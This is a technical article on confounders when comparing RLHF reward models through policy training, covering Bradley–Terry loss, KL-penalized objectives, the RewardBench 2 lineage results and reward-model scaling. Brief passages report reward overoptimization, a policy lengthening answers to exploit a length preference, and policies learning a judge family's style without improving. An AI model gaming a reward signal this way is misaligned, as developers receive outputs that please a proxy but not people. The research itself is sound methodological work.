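# Confounders and controls when comparing reward models through policy training

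## What it means to compare reward models by training policies with them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the model it starts from is called the initial policy.

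Researchers can judge a reward model by a static metric, which measures how often it correctly ranks a fixed set of responses whose true order is known. They can also train a policy with the reward model and measure how good the policy is. Developers care about the trained policy, but training one takes far more compute than running a benchmark, so several groups have checked whether the metric predicts the outcome. This is difficult to check because reward models with different metric scores usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences affect the trained policy on their own.

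### Training a reward model on ranked pairs

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then train a reward model on preferences, and finally train the SFT model against that reward model. The SFT model often supplies the starting weights for both the policy and the reward model. To turn it into a reward model, developers add a linear layer that outputs a single number.

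The preference data consist of pairs. For a prompt x, an annotator has compared two responses and marked a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The standard loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

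Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a model of choice in which the person perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

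−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This loss is about 0.05 when the winner leads by three points, 0.69 for a tie, and 3.05 when the loser leads by three points.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the scores. Some developers shift the scores to a mean of zero after training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, instead add a penalty on squared scores to the loss, which keeps the scores near zero.

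The most common static metric is accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Some benchmarks use larger sets of responses. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Both forms of accuracy depend on the order of the scores, not the distance between them.

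### Training a policy against a reward model

In the final stage the developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and π_ref is a reference model, normally the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy produces, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 2 nats, the policy gives a typical response of its own about e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability that the initial policy gave it. The KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses. The penalty is optional. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)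 notes that many training codes for reasoning models now switch it off. Researchers can still measure how far such a policy has moved.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the initial policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 1. With β = 1 the optimal policy produces the better-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.5 about 7.4 times as often. A constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels out. A constant that multiplies them does not, since the formula contains the scores only in the ratio r/β.

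If training reached this optimum, the resulting policy would depend only on the reward model, β and the initial policy. In practice training doesn't reach it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is impossible to compute, so training algorithms work from samples and stop after a limited number of steps. The resulting policy therefore also depends on the algorithm, the learning rate, the number of steps and the random draws made during training. Five algorithms appear repeatedly in the literature.

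- PPO (proximal policy optimization) raises or lowers the probability of each token according to how much better or worse than expected things turned out, using a second network (the critic) for the expectation and clipping the updates to keep them small.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and compares the reward of each whole response with the average reward of the others, with no critic.
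- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group of responses, but subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and clips its updates as PPO does.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on a fixed set of ranked pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, putting β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] in the place of the score, and so needs no separate reward model.
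- Online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it, samples fresh responses from the current policy at every step, lets a reward model pick the best and the worst, and applies the DPO loss to that pair.

Plain DPO on a fixed dataset uses no separate reward model, so it cannot be used to compare reward models and appears in comparisons as a baseline. In the other four methods, the reward model scores on-policy outputs, which are responses sampled from the policy as it changes. Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's prompts or responses look very different from those it scores during policy training.

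Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the language model. The language model produces N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The selected responses follow a new distribution, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its KL divergence from the original as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. This formula depends only on N, so the KL budget is the same for every reward model. The units of the scores have no effect because only the top rank counts, and there is no learning rate to choose. Best-of-N therefore avoids many of the difficulties of policy training, but can miss properties of a reward model that matter only in training.

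### The design of a validation study

To find out whether a metric predicts outcomes, researchers need a measure of how good the trained policy is. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The large model's score is the gold reward, which is treated as the truth within the experiment. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward, and the policy optimizes only that. Researchers can then measure the gold reward of any policy at any point in training. The drawback is that the gold reward also comes from a reward model, with its own training history and errors, so the experiment measures how well a proxy recovers that model's judgments and only indirectly how well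 it recovers people's. Other researchers use the policy's average score on a set of benchmarks, or how often a judge prefers its responses to those of the initial policy.

Wen and colleagues write the design out in four steps:

1. Train a reward model on preference data.
2. Measure its error against the gold reward on a test set. This is the static metric.
3. Optimize the initial policy against the reward model.
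4. Measure the regret of the resulting policy, meaning how far its gold reward falls short of what was attainable.

Regret can be defined relative to the best policy within a given KL divergence of the initial policy. Since nobody can find that policy, researchers can train a second policy directly on the gold reward with exactly the same settings and compare the two gains in gold score. If training on the gold reward raises the gold score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, training on the proxy achieves 75% of the gain from training on the gold reward.

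The researchers repeat these steps for several reward models, record a metric and an outcome for each, and compute the correlation between the two. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the metric and outcome follow a straight line, while a Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) and *R-Align* (2026) all use versions of this design.

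The unit of analysis is the reward model, so each reward model provides one data point. Using thousands of test prompts makes each data point more precise but does not add new ones, and each new data point requires at least one training run.

### What else can differ between two runs

The correlation has its intended meaning only if the training runs used to compute it differ in reward quality and little else, but they can differ in many other ways.

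- How the developer made the reward model: its base model and lineage (the chain of models it descends from), its number of parameters, its preference data, the source of the responses in those data, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.
- The form of its output: the zero point, units and spread of the scores, the longest input it accepts, and whether it returns a number directly or writes out a verdict that software then converts into one.
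- Its fit with the policy: a common lineage, similar prompts in the two training sets, and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's own tokenizer in their PPO runs, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. Such a restriction removes one difference, but it also narrows the range of reward models to which the findings apply.
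- The training run: the initial policy, the prompts, the algorithm, the learning rate, the batch size, β, the number of responses per prompt, the length limit, the number of steps, how many settings the researchers tried, how they chose the checkpoint to report, and how far the policy moved.
- The measurement: the choice of gold reward model, benchmark or judge, the sampling temperature, and any kinship between the gold reward model and one of the proxies.
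- Chance: the random seed for the reward model's training, for the policy's training and for the evaluation.

Researchers can hold some confounders fixed, such as the initial policy and the prompts, but how far the policy moves is a result of the training run and depends partly on the reward model.

### Confounders, mediators and noise

A confounder is a factor, other than the property under study, that varies with the reward models and affects the outcome. Tuning effort is one example. Suppose a team's new reward model has the highest accuracy in its comparison, and the team spends a week finding a good learning rate for it but runs the older reward models at default settings. The new model's policy comes out best, so accuracy appears to predict the outcome, though the learning rate may fully explain the result. If the team had tuned a less accurate model instead, the same mistake would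 have hidden a real relationship. Repeating the runs does not help, because every repetition has the same imbalance.

A mediator is a property of the reward model through which it affects the policy. The main example here is reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a given policy's responses to one prompt. If a reward model clearly separates a policy's good answers from its mediocre ones, the policy receives a stronger signal and may improve faster. Forcing all reward models to have the same variance removes this advantage, which is part of what made one reward model better than another. But variance also depends on the units of the scores, which carry no information about the responses. Razin and colleagues therefore bring their reward models to a common scale before comparing variances, so that the remaining differences reflect separation between responses. Whether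 to equalize the variance too depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a reward model for use wants to measure its whole effect, including the part that comes through variance, while someone trying to isolate the contribution of accuracy has reason to hold the variance fixed.

Noise is variation unrelated to any property of the reward model. Two runs with the same reward model and settings but different random seeds produce different policies. Repeating runs helps, and Razin and colleagues, for example, report the mean and standard deviation of three runs. Random error in the measured outcomes tends to pull a correlation toward zero, whereas a confounder can push it either way. Having few reward models adds further uncertainty. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.5 across 17 reward models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.79.

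Whether a variable is a confounder depends on the question. For a researcher who asks whether a reward model's accuracy predicts outcomes, the model's size is a possible confounder because it may affect both accuracy and outcomes. For a developer deciding whether a larger reward model is worth its cost, size is the variable being tested, so a comparison that held it constant would be useless.

### Three comparisons for three questions

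For this reason, there is no single fair comparison. Three designs are in use or worth considering, and each can be used to answer a reasonable question.

In a fixed-recipe comparison, the researcher trains policies with every reward model using the same settings. This is useful to a team that has a working pipeline and wants to know which reward model to use in it. If a reward model does badly because its scores are too small for the pipeline's β, that counts against it, because the team would have the same problem. The weakness of this comparison is that somebody chose the settings while working with a particular reward model, which gives an advantage to reward models that resemble it.

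A matched-KL comparison evaluates policies at the same measured KL divergence from the initial policy, to find which reward model gives the most quality for a given amount of movement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formalizes this by having the policy maximize expected proxy reward subject to a KL divergence of at most K, then measuring the gold reward R(K) it earns. A researcher can save checkpoints throughout each run, measure KL divergence and gold reward at each, and compare gold reward at a common value of K. Giving every run the same β does not match their KL divergences, because β sets only the penalty per nat, and different reward models will move the policy by different amounts under the same penalty. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across different algorithms. A policy can drift in directions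 unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without changing quality. The same divergence can also reflect different changes under different algorithms, so the comparison is safest when all the runs use the same one.

The tuned comparison gives every reward model the same search budget, for example twelve combinations of learning rate and β, and compares them, each at its own best settings. It suits a developer who will tune the pipeline anyway and wants to know which reward model can do best after tuning. Ten reward models with twelve settings and three seeds require 360 training runs, against 30 for a fixed recipe. The researcher also has to confirm the winning settings on fresh runs, because picking the best of twelve noisy results partly selects for luck.

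Different comparisons can favor different reward models. Suppose reward model A produces scores in a narrow range and reward model B in a wide one. Under the same training recipe, A's policy moves 1 nat of KL from its starting point and gains 0.3 points of gold reward, while B's moves 6 nats and gains 0.5. B's policy had gained only 0.2 when it had moved 1 nat. After a search over training settings, A's policy gains 0.7 and B's gains 0.6. A is better at matched KL and after tuning, but a team that cannot change its recipe should still use B.

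## Shared ancestry of the reward model and the policy

A developer can build a reward model from almost any language model, and this choice alone changes the benchmark score. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 different chat models on the same preference data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They compared models of similar size on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The best base model in each size group beat the usual choice, a model from Meta's Llama 3 series, by 3% to 14%.

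If the base model also affects how well a reward model trains a given policy, lineage affects both the metric and the outcome, and a study that mixes lineages can produce almost any correlation between them. The main evidence for this comes from the PPO runs in RewardBench 2.

### The RewardBench 2 experiments

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with different base models, preference data, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and used 17 of them for PPO. Every PPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from the Tulu preference mix, a set of 270,000 response pairs judged by GPT-4o. The PPO learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ with linear decay, and β was 0.05.

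The outcome was the policy's average score on nine benchmarks. For each run, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint, which inflates the scores of noisy runs. The initial policy averaged 54.1, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, which the institute trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

A second experiment tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Across the reward models, the average quality of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the score on RewardBench 2.

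The 17 reward models in the PPO experiment fall into four groups.

| Base model and data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data including the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Tulu base, Tulu mix with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
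| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

The nine ordinary reward models with a Tulu base each improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points, although their benchmark scores span 19 points. The three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, have the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores of the 17 but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

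A team choosing from this list by benchmark score would pick the reward model at 72.9 and get a policy that scores 54.5, barely above where it started. The lowest-scoring of the nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models, trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, scores 49.8 on the benchmark but would have produced a policy at 60.2.

The groups differ in more than their base models, but a few reward models differ almost only in their base model. Two started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained for one epoch on the Tulu mix at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. A third started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the same data, learning rate and number of epochs. It scores higher than the Tulu-based pair on the benchmark (69.4, against 60.0 and 59.1) and in best-of-16 (54.7, against 53.6 and 53.0), but its policy after PPO scores lower (56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3). The gap between policies is wider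 with the Tulu and Skywork data combined. Two Llama-based reward models produced policies at 54.5 and 55.8, and a Tulu-based one with the same settings produced a policy at 60.4.

These comparisons also give a rough idea of the noise. The two Tulu-based reward models with identical listed settings led to policies 0.8 points apart, and the two Llama-based ones to policies 1.3 points apart. The gaps between base models are clearly larger, at 3.1 to 5.9 points. Still, all the evidence on mismatched lineage comes from three reward models that share one base and were tested on one policy.

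### How the choice of reward models sets the correlation

The 17 pairs of benchmark and PPO scores yield very different Pearson correlations depending on which reward models are in the pool.

| Pool | Reward models | Correlation of benchmark and PPO score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 |
| All except the lowest scorer | 16 | +0.21 |
| All except the three with flipped preferences | 14 | −0.72 |
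| Tulu base and Tulu prompts, with the flipped ones | 12 | +0.88 |
| Tulu base and Tulu prompts, without the flipped ones | 9 | −0.26 |

The first row alone suggests that the benchmark predicts PPO results fairly well, but an equally correct calculation that excludes the three deliberately bad reward models gives a strong negative relationship.

The lowest scorer got 6.1% on the benchmark, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer worse responses. PPO with this reward model lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Calculating a Pearson correlation involves multiplying each reward model's distance from the average benchmark score by its distance from the average outcome, then adding up the products. This reward model is 50.5 points below the first average and 19.1 below the second, so its product is about 966. The total for all 17 reward models is about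 1,119, so this one supplies 86% of it. The Spearman correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is −0.04 for the same 17.

The extreme case matters much less within the Tulu lineage. The correlation is still 0.88 without the lowest scorer of the 12, because the other two reward models with flipped preferences also have low benchmark scores and poor outcomes. The benchmark can therefore be used to distinguish broken reward models from working ones of the same lineage. It has not been shown to predict outcomes among the nine working ones. Their outcomes lie within 1.2 points of each other, about as much as repeated runs differ, and their correlation of −0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to 0.49. Malik and colleagues describe the same pattern as a rough signal at the low end followed by saturation.

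The negative correlation (−0.72) across the pool of 14 reward models comes mostly from a difference between groups. The Llama-based models have higher benchmark scores and worse outcomes than the Tulu-based ones, so a line fitted to all the points slopes downward, even though scores and outcomes have no clear relationship within the Tulu group. The usual confidence interval for the correlation, about −0.91 to −0.31, assumes that the 14 models are independent draws. But the three Llama-based models share a base model, so they provide little more than one observation about the effect of lineage.

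The same problem appears with another accuracy benchmark, the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on it, and the three Llama-based ones reach 88.6 to 89.3, while the nine ordinary Tulu-based ones reach 76.2 to 85.9. Over the same pool of 14, the original RewardBench scores correlate with the PPO scores at −0.81. Best-of-16 scores are no better at predicting PPO results. In this pool, they correlate at +0.66 with RewardBench 2 but at −0.54 with the PPO scores.

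Many validation studies pick reward models from public leaderboards, where some model families are much more common than others. Ahrabian and colleagues found that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were based on Llama 3 models. If a study uses such a selection to train a policy from another family, most of its reward models will be mismatched with the policy. If the policy is a Llama model, only the few reward models from other families will be mismatched, and their results can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

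### A mismatch in training prompts

Two of the 17 reward models share the policy's base model but were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues built both from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained them only on the Skywork preference mix, a curated set of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix. The resulting policies scored 58.5 with the reward model trained for one epoch and 57.0 with the one trained for two. Both scored lower than every policy trained with one of the nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models whose training data included the Tulu mix.

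The loss in policy performance is smaller than for the Llama-based reward models. The one-epoch Skywork reward model led to a policy 1.0 to 1.8 points worse than those from the two reward models trained on the Tulu mix with otherwise identical settings, a gap that is hard to tell from noise. The Skywork reward model's own benchmark score was 5.6 to 6.5 points higher than theirs. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised the policy's score to 60.4.

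The two datasets also differ in more than their prompts. The Tulu mix has more than three times as many pairs, its responses come from other models, and its labels come from a different source. To isolate the effect of the prompts, a researcher could draw two sets of equal size from different sources, have the same models answer both and the same judge label the answers, and train one reward model on each set.

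Best-of-N also distinguishes the prompt mismatch from the lineage mismatch. The Skywork-only reward models score only 49.2 and 50.0 in best-of-16, so they are already worse at choosing among the initial policy's responses. The Llama-based reward models do better than all the others in best-of-16, and their weakness appears only in PPO. The two problems probably have different causes. They also contribute differently to the correlation, which stays at about −0.7 when the Skywork-only reward models are removed from the pool of 14.

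### Preference for text from the same family

One possible reason for a lineage effect is that a reward model gives higher scores to text written by related models. RewardBench 2 contains responses from 20 models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, so this bias could also change the benchmark score. It would raise the score when a related model wrote the correct response and lower it when a related model wrote an incorrect one. A test for this bias has to compare how each reward model ranks a text among others, not the raw scores, because each reward model scores in its own units.

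Most evidence on family preference concerns language models that judge text by writing out a verdict. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 such judges and found that eight favored their own text, nine disfavored it, and three were close to neutral. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated self-preference and family preference separately, controlling for response quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own text higher scores than its quality explained, while Llama 3 8B gave its own text lower ones. Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for their families.

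Other results suggest the opposite. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable score advantage for a model's own text, but it cites an experiment with four families of open models in which no judge scored its own output and judges still favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. It also cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge finds easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it. That would produce a family preference whenever related models write alike, even if judges did not recognize text from their own family.

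*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading reward models that output a number. It scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer to a prompt and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The top-scoring words consistently expressed different human values depending on whether the reward model was built from Llama or Google's Gemma. These differences also appeared in the probabilities that the base models themselves assign to words, and they persisted in new reward models trained with the same source and amount of data. Training on the same preference data therefore does not fully remove the base model's influence on a reward model's judgments.

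A family preference doesn't automatically affect PPO, though, because all the responses in training come from one policy. If they all have the style of the reward model's family and the reward model adds two points to each for it, the two points cancel like any other constant. The preference has an effect only when some of the policy's responses have more of the style than others, and training then pushes the policy toward it. With a Llama-based reward model, much of the change in a Tulu policy might therefore make it sound more like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without improving its answers. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happened in the RewardBench 2 runs.

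Using a reward model and a policy from the same family may also cause harm. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains a model to act as a caregiver, used a large Qwen model as the judge supplying rewards to a smaller Qwen policy. The concern was that the policy would learn phrases and sentence lengths that Qwen models score highly, without providing better care. The study therefore also scored the final policy with DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured how far the two judges agreed. A validation study needs the same precaution for its outcome measure, because if the evaluating judge is from the same family as some of the reward models, the outcome may favor those reward models for reasons unrelated to quality.

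### Does lineage cause the gap?

Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model from the same lineage as the policy. Their matched comparisons support this for Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but do not show which aspect of the lineage matters.

"Lineage" has an unusually narrow meaning here. Both the Tulu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward models are closely related to the policy, and any differences between them arose after pretraining. The distance between them cannot depend only on how much further training the reward model's base received, because two reward models started from Tulu 3 8B RL, which went through two more training stages after SFT, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9. The restriction to one tokenizer excluded less closely related models. Malik and colleagues' best reward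 model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores 73.3 on the benchmark, higher than any they used for PPO, but its effect on a Tulu policy is unknown.

In the best-of-16 results, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was also the initial policy. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that these reward models misjudge the policy's responses, but at least three other explanations remain.

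- **Units.** A reward model with a narrow range of scores faces a heavier KL penalty in effect, and best-of-N would not reveal this.
- **Reward variance.** The Llama-based reward models may give the policy's responses to each training prompt nearly equal scores, in the right order but too close together to provide a strong signal. Razin and colleagues prove that this can make different reward models best for different policies.
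- **Errors further out.** Best-of-16 moves only about 1.8 nats from the initial policy. PPO can move further, to responses that the Llama-based reward models may judge badly.

Malik and colleagues report no reward normalization, reward variances or KL divergences for the PPO runs, so their results cannot separate these explanations. The KL divergences alone would help. If they were small for the policies trained with Llama-based reward models, the reward signal was probably too weak. If they were large despite a gain of only one or two points, the policies had moved in the wrong direction.

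They made one check, repeating the runs for the mismatched reward models with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. Because only r/β matters at the optimum, this is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5. The Llama-based reward models are therefore unlikely to have failed only because their scores were slightly too small for the recipe, but a larger difference in scale could still explain the gap. If their scores had one-fifth of the spread of the Tulu-based scores, β = 0.0325 would act on them like β = 0.16 on the Tulu-based ones, which is more than three times the 0.05 used for those models. They also didn't test a higher β, which would have been the right test if the Llama-based scores were too large. More accurate reward models often have larger gaps between their scores, since the Bradley–Terry loss falls as the gap on a correctly ranked pair grows.

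Higher accuracy might even make a reward model worse for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes a simplified policy that answers one prompt and follows exact gradients. At each step, a response gains probability in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. A mediocre response that the policy often gives can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it rarely gives, and the paper proves that training can stall around the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this. The paper also shows that errors on responses the initial policy almost never gives have little effect on training. In both results, the value of a reward model depends on which responses a particular policy tends to give, and an average accuracy over responses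 from 20 models cannot measure that. Whether this explains the results for the Llama-based reward models is untested.

*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which predates RewardBench 2, also found that the fit between a reward model and a policy matters. Improving the two models separately stopped producing gains in RLHF, and the reward model's scores for the policy's responses disagreed with human preferences 35% of the time. The researchers built an automatic measure of how much each training example makes the two models' judgments diverge, and using it to filter the RL data improved the result by 4.5%. The study supports the general idea that fit matters, but it treats fit as varying from example to example and does not show that shared ancestry produces it.

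No direct replication of the lineage gap seems to have appeared, but the ranking of the two base models on static benchmarks depends on the training data. In Malik and colleagues' experiments with the Tulu mix, the reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led the one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT by about ten points on RewardBench. When Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from the same two base models on HelpSteer2-Preference, the Tulu-based one scored slightly higher, at 84.2 against 83.2. If Malik and colleagues had used HelpSteer2 data, the mismatched reward model might not have scored higher on the benchmark, and the negative correlation might have disappeared even if the effect on PPO had stayed the same.

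### A crossed design

The RewardBench 2 experiment used only one initial policy, so it also cannot rule out that reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give poor results when used to train any policy, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself. Testing this would require training each of several policies with reward models built from each of several starting models.

The smallest version has two policies and two bases. Write G(T, L) for the improvement of the Tulu policy when it trains with a Llama-based reward model, and the other three combinations likewise. The benefit of a shared lineage is then

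½ · [G(T, T) + G(L, L) − G(T, L) − G(L, T)].

The difference cancels out if one policy improves more than the other by the same amount under every reward model, or if one base model produces reward models that are better by the same amount for every policy.

Existing results include two of the four gains needed for this comparison. With reward models trained on the Tulu mix at the same settings, the Tulu policy gained about 5.8 points from Tulu-based reward models and 2.3 from the Llama-based one. If a Llama policy gained 4 points from a Llama-based reward model and 1 from a Tulu-based one, the benefit of shared lineage would be ½ · (5.8 + 4 − 2.3 − 1) = 3.25 points. If it instead gained 1 point from the Llama-based reward model and 4.5 from the Tulu-based one, the benefit would be ½ · (5.8 + 1 − 2.3 − 4.5) = 0, and we should conclude that the Llama-based reward model is worse for training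 both policies.

To separate lineage from scale and variance, the researcher would repeat the whole grid with two versions of rescaled scores. The first version divides each reward model's scores by their typical spread over the pooled responses from all the policies. This removes arbitrary units but preserves differences in how well a reward model separates each policy's responses. The second version computes the divisor separately for each pair of reward model and policy, which removes those differences too. If the benefit of shared lineage disappears in the first version, it came from units. If it disappears only in the second, related reward models help by spreading out the scores of the policy's responses more. If it remains in both, the cause is which responses the reward models prefer. Three policies, three bases, three seeds and three treatments of the scores (raw and the two rescaled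 versions) require 81 training runs.

Before training any policies, the researcher could sample several responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, score them with the existing Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models, and compare the spread of the scores within each prompt. This would take much less compute than policy training. If the spreads were similar, units and initial reward variance would become unlikely explanations.

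A grid of chat models descended from Llama 3.1 8B, such as the Tulu models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Hermes 3, would largely avoid the tokenizer problem, but it would cover only close relatives. A wider test could use Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models from one developer with both Llama and Qwen bases. *PoEM* (2026) has already used five of these models as rewards for PPO. Until someone runs such a grid, it is safer for developers to follow Malik and colleagues' advice to copy the data and training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a base from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

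## Size of the reward model and size of the policy

All 17 reward models in the RewardBench 2 PPO experiment have about 8 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap between lineages in that experiment. Other comparisons mix sizes. A larger reward model usually scores higher on the static metric and lets the policy train longer before its quality falls, but it takes more compute at every step. When a team tests a new training method on a larger reward model than the baseline's, the better policy may come from the extra parameters rather than the new method.

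In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built reward models from Qwen2.5 chat models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Scores on RewardBench rose with each increase in size, from 91.98 to 95.15. They then trained the same 7B policy with each reward model. The largest gave the best result on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, and about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than the smallest. The policy trained with the 7B reward model did much worse on ArenaHard once the score was adjusted for style. Its answers had grown longer during training, which suggests that it was exploiting a preference for length.

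Size can also change which training recipe works. With the 7B reward model, Wang and colleagues kept training stable for 950 steps instead of 350 by averaging the loss within each response first and squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1. With the 72B reward model, a run without these measures or a KL penalty did about as well as one with them. The two tests used different policies, so reward model size may not fully explain the difference. Still, a fixed recipe without such measures could favor large reward models.

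Running the reward model can take as much compute as training the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run the reward model that scored its responses. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours in total.

### Early results on size

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy with each of their proxy reward models, which differed in size but were trained on the same amount of data. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and larger reward models reached higher peaks. Their fitted curves have one coefficient for the initial gain and another for the later decline. In PPO, the first coefficient could be the same for every size, while the second shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A difference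 between sizes may therefore not appear in a short training run even if it would in a longer one.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3 reward models of 1.7B to 14B that score responses without reasoning first. Larger reward models generally raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but the score had fallen sharply by the end of training at every size.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether size matters beyond its effect on the reward model's error. They compared reward models that had reached the same validation loss through different combinations of size and data, and found weak evidence that these were equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling. If this were true in general, size would matter only through the error that validation loss measures, and a study could adjust for that error instead of size.

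They compared only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model, and they also found that larger reward models bring only modest gains. With a larger policy, the same reward model can therefore look worse when measured by improvement over the initial policy, but better when measured by the final score.

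### A scaling study of generative reward models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varies the sizes of both the reward model and the policy in creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. Each generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads two stories and writes out which is better. A judge returns only a choice, so differences in reward scale cannot confound the comparison.

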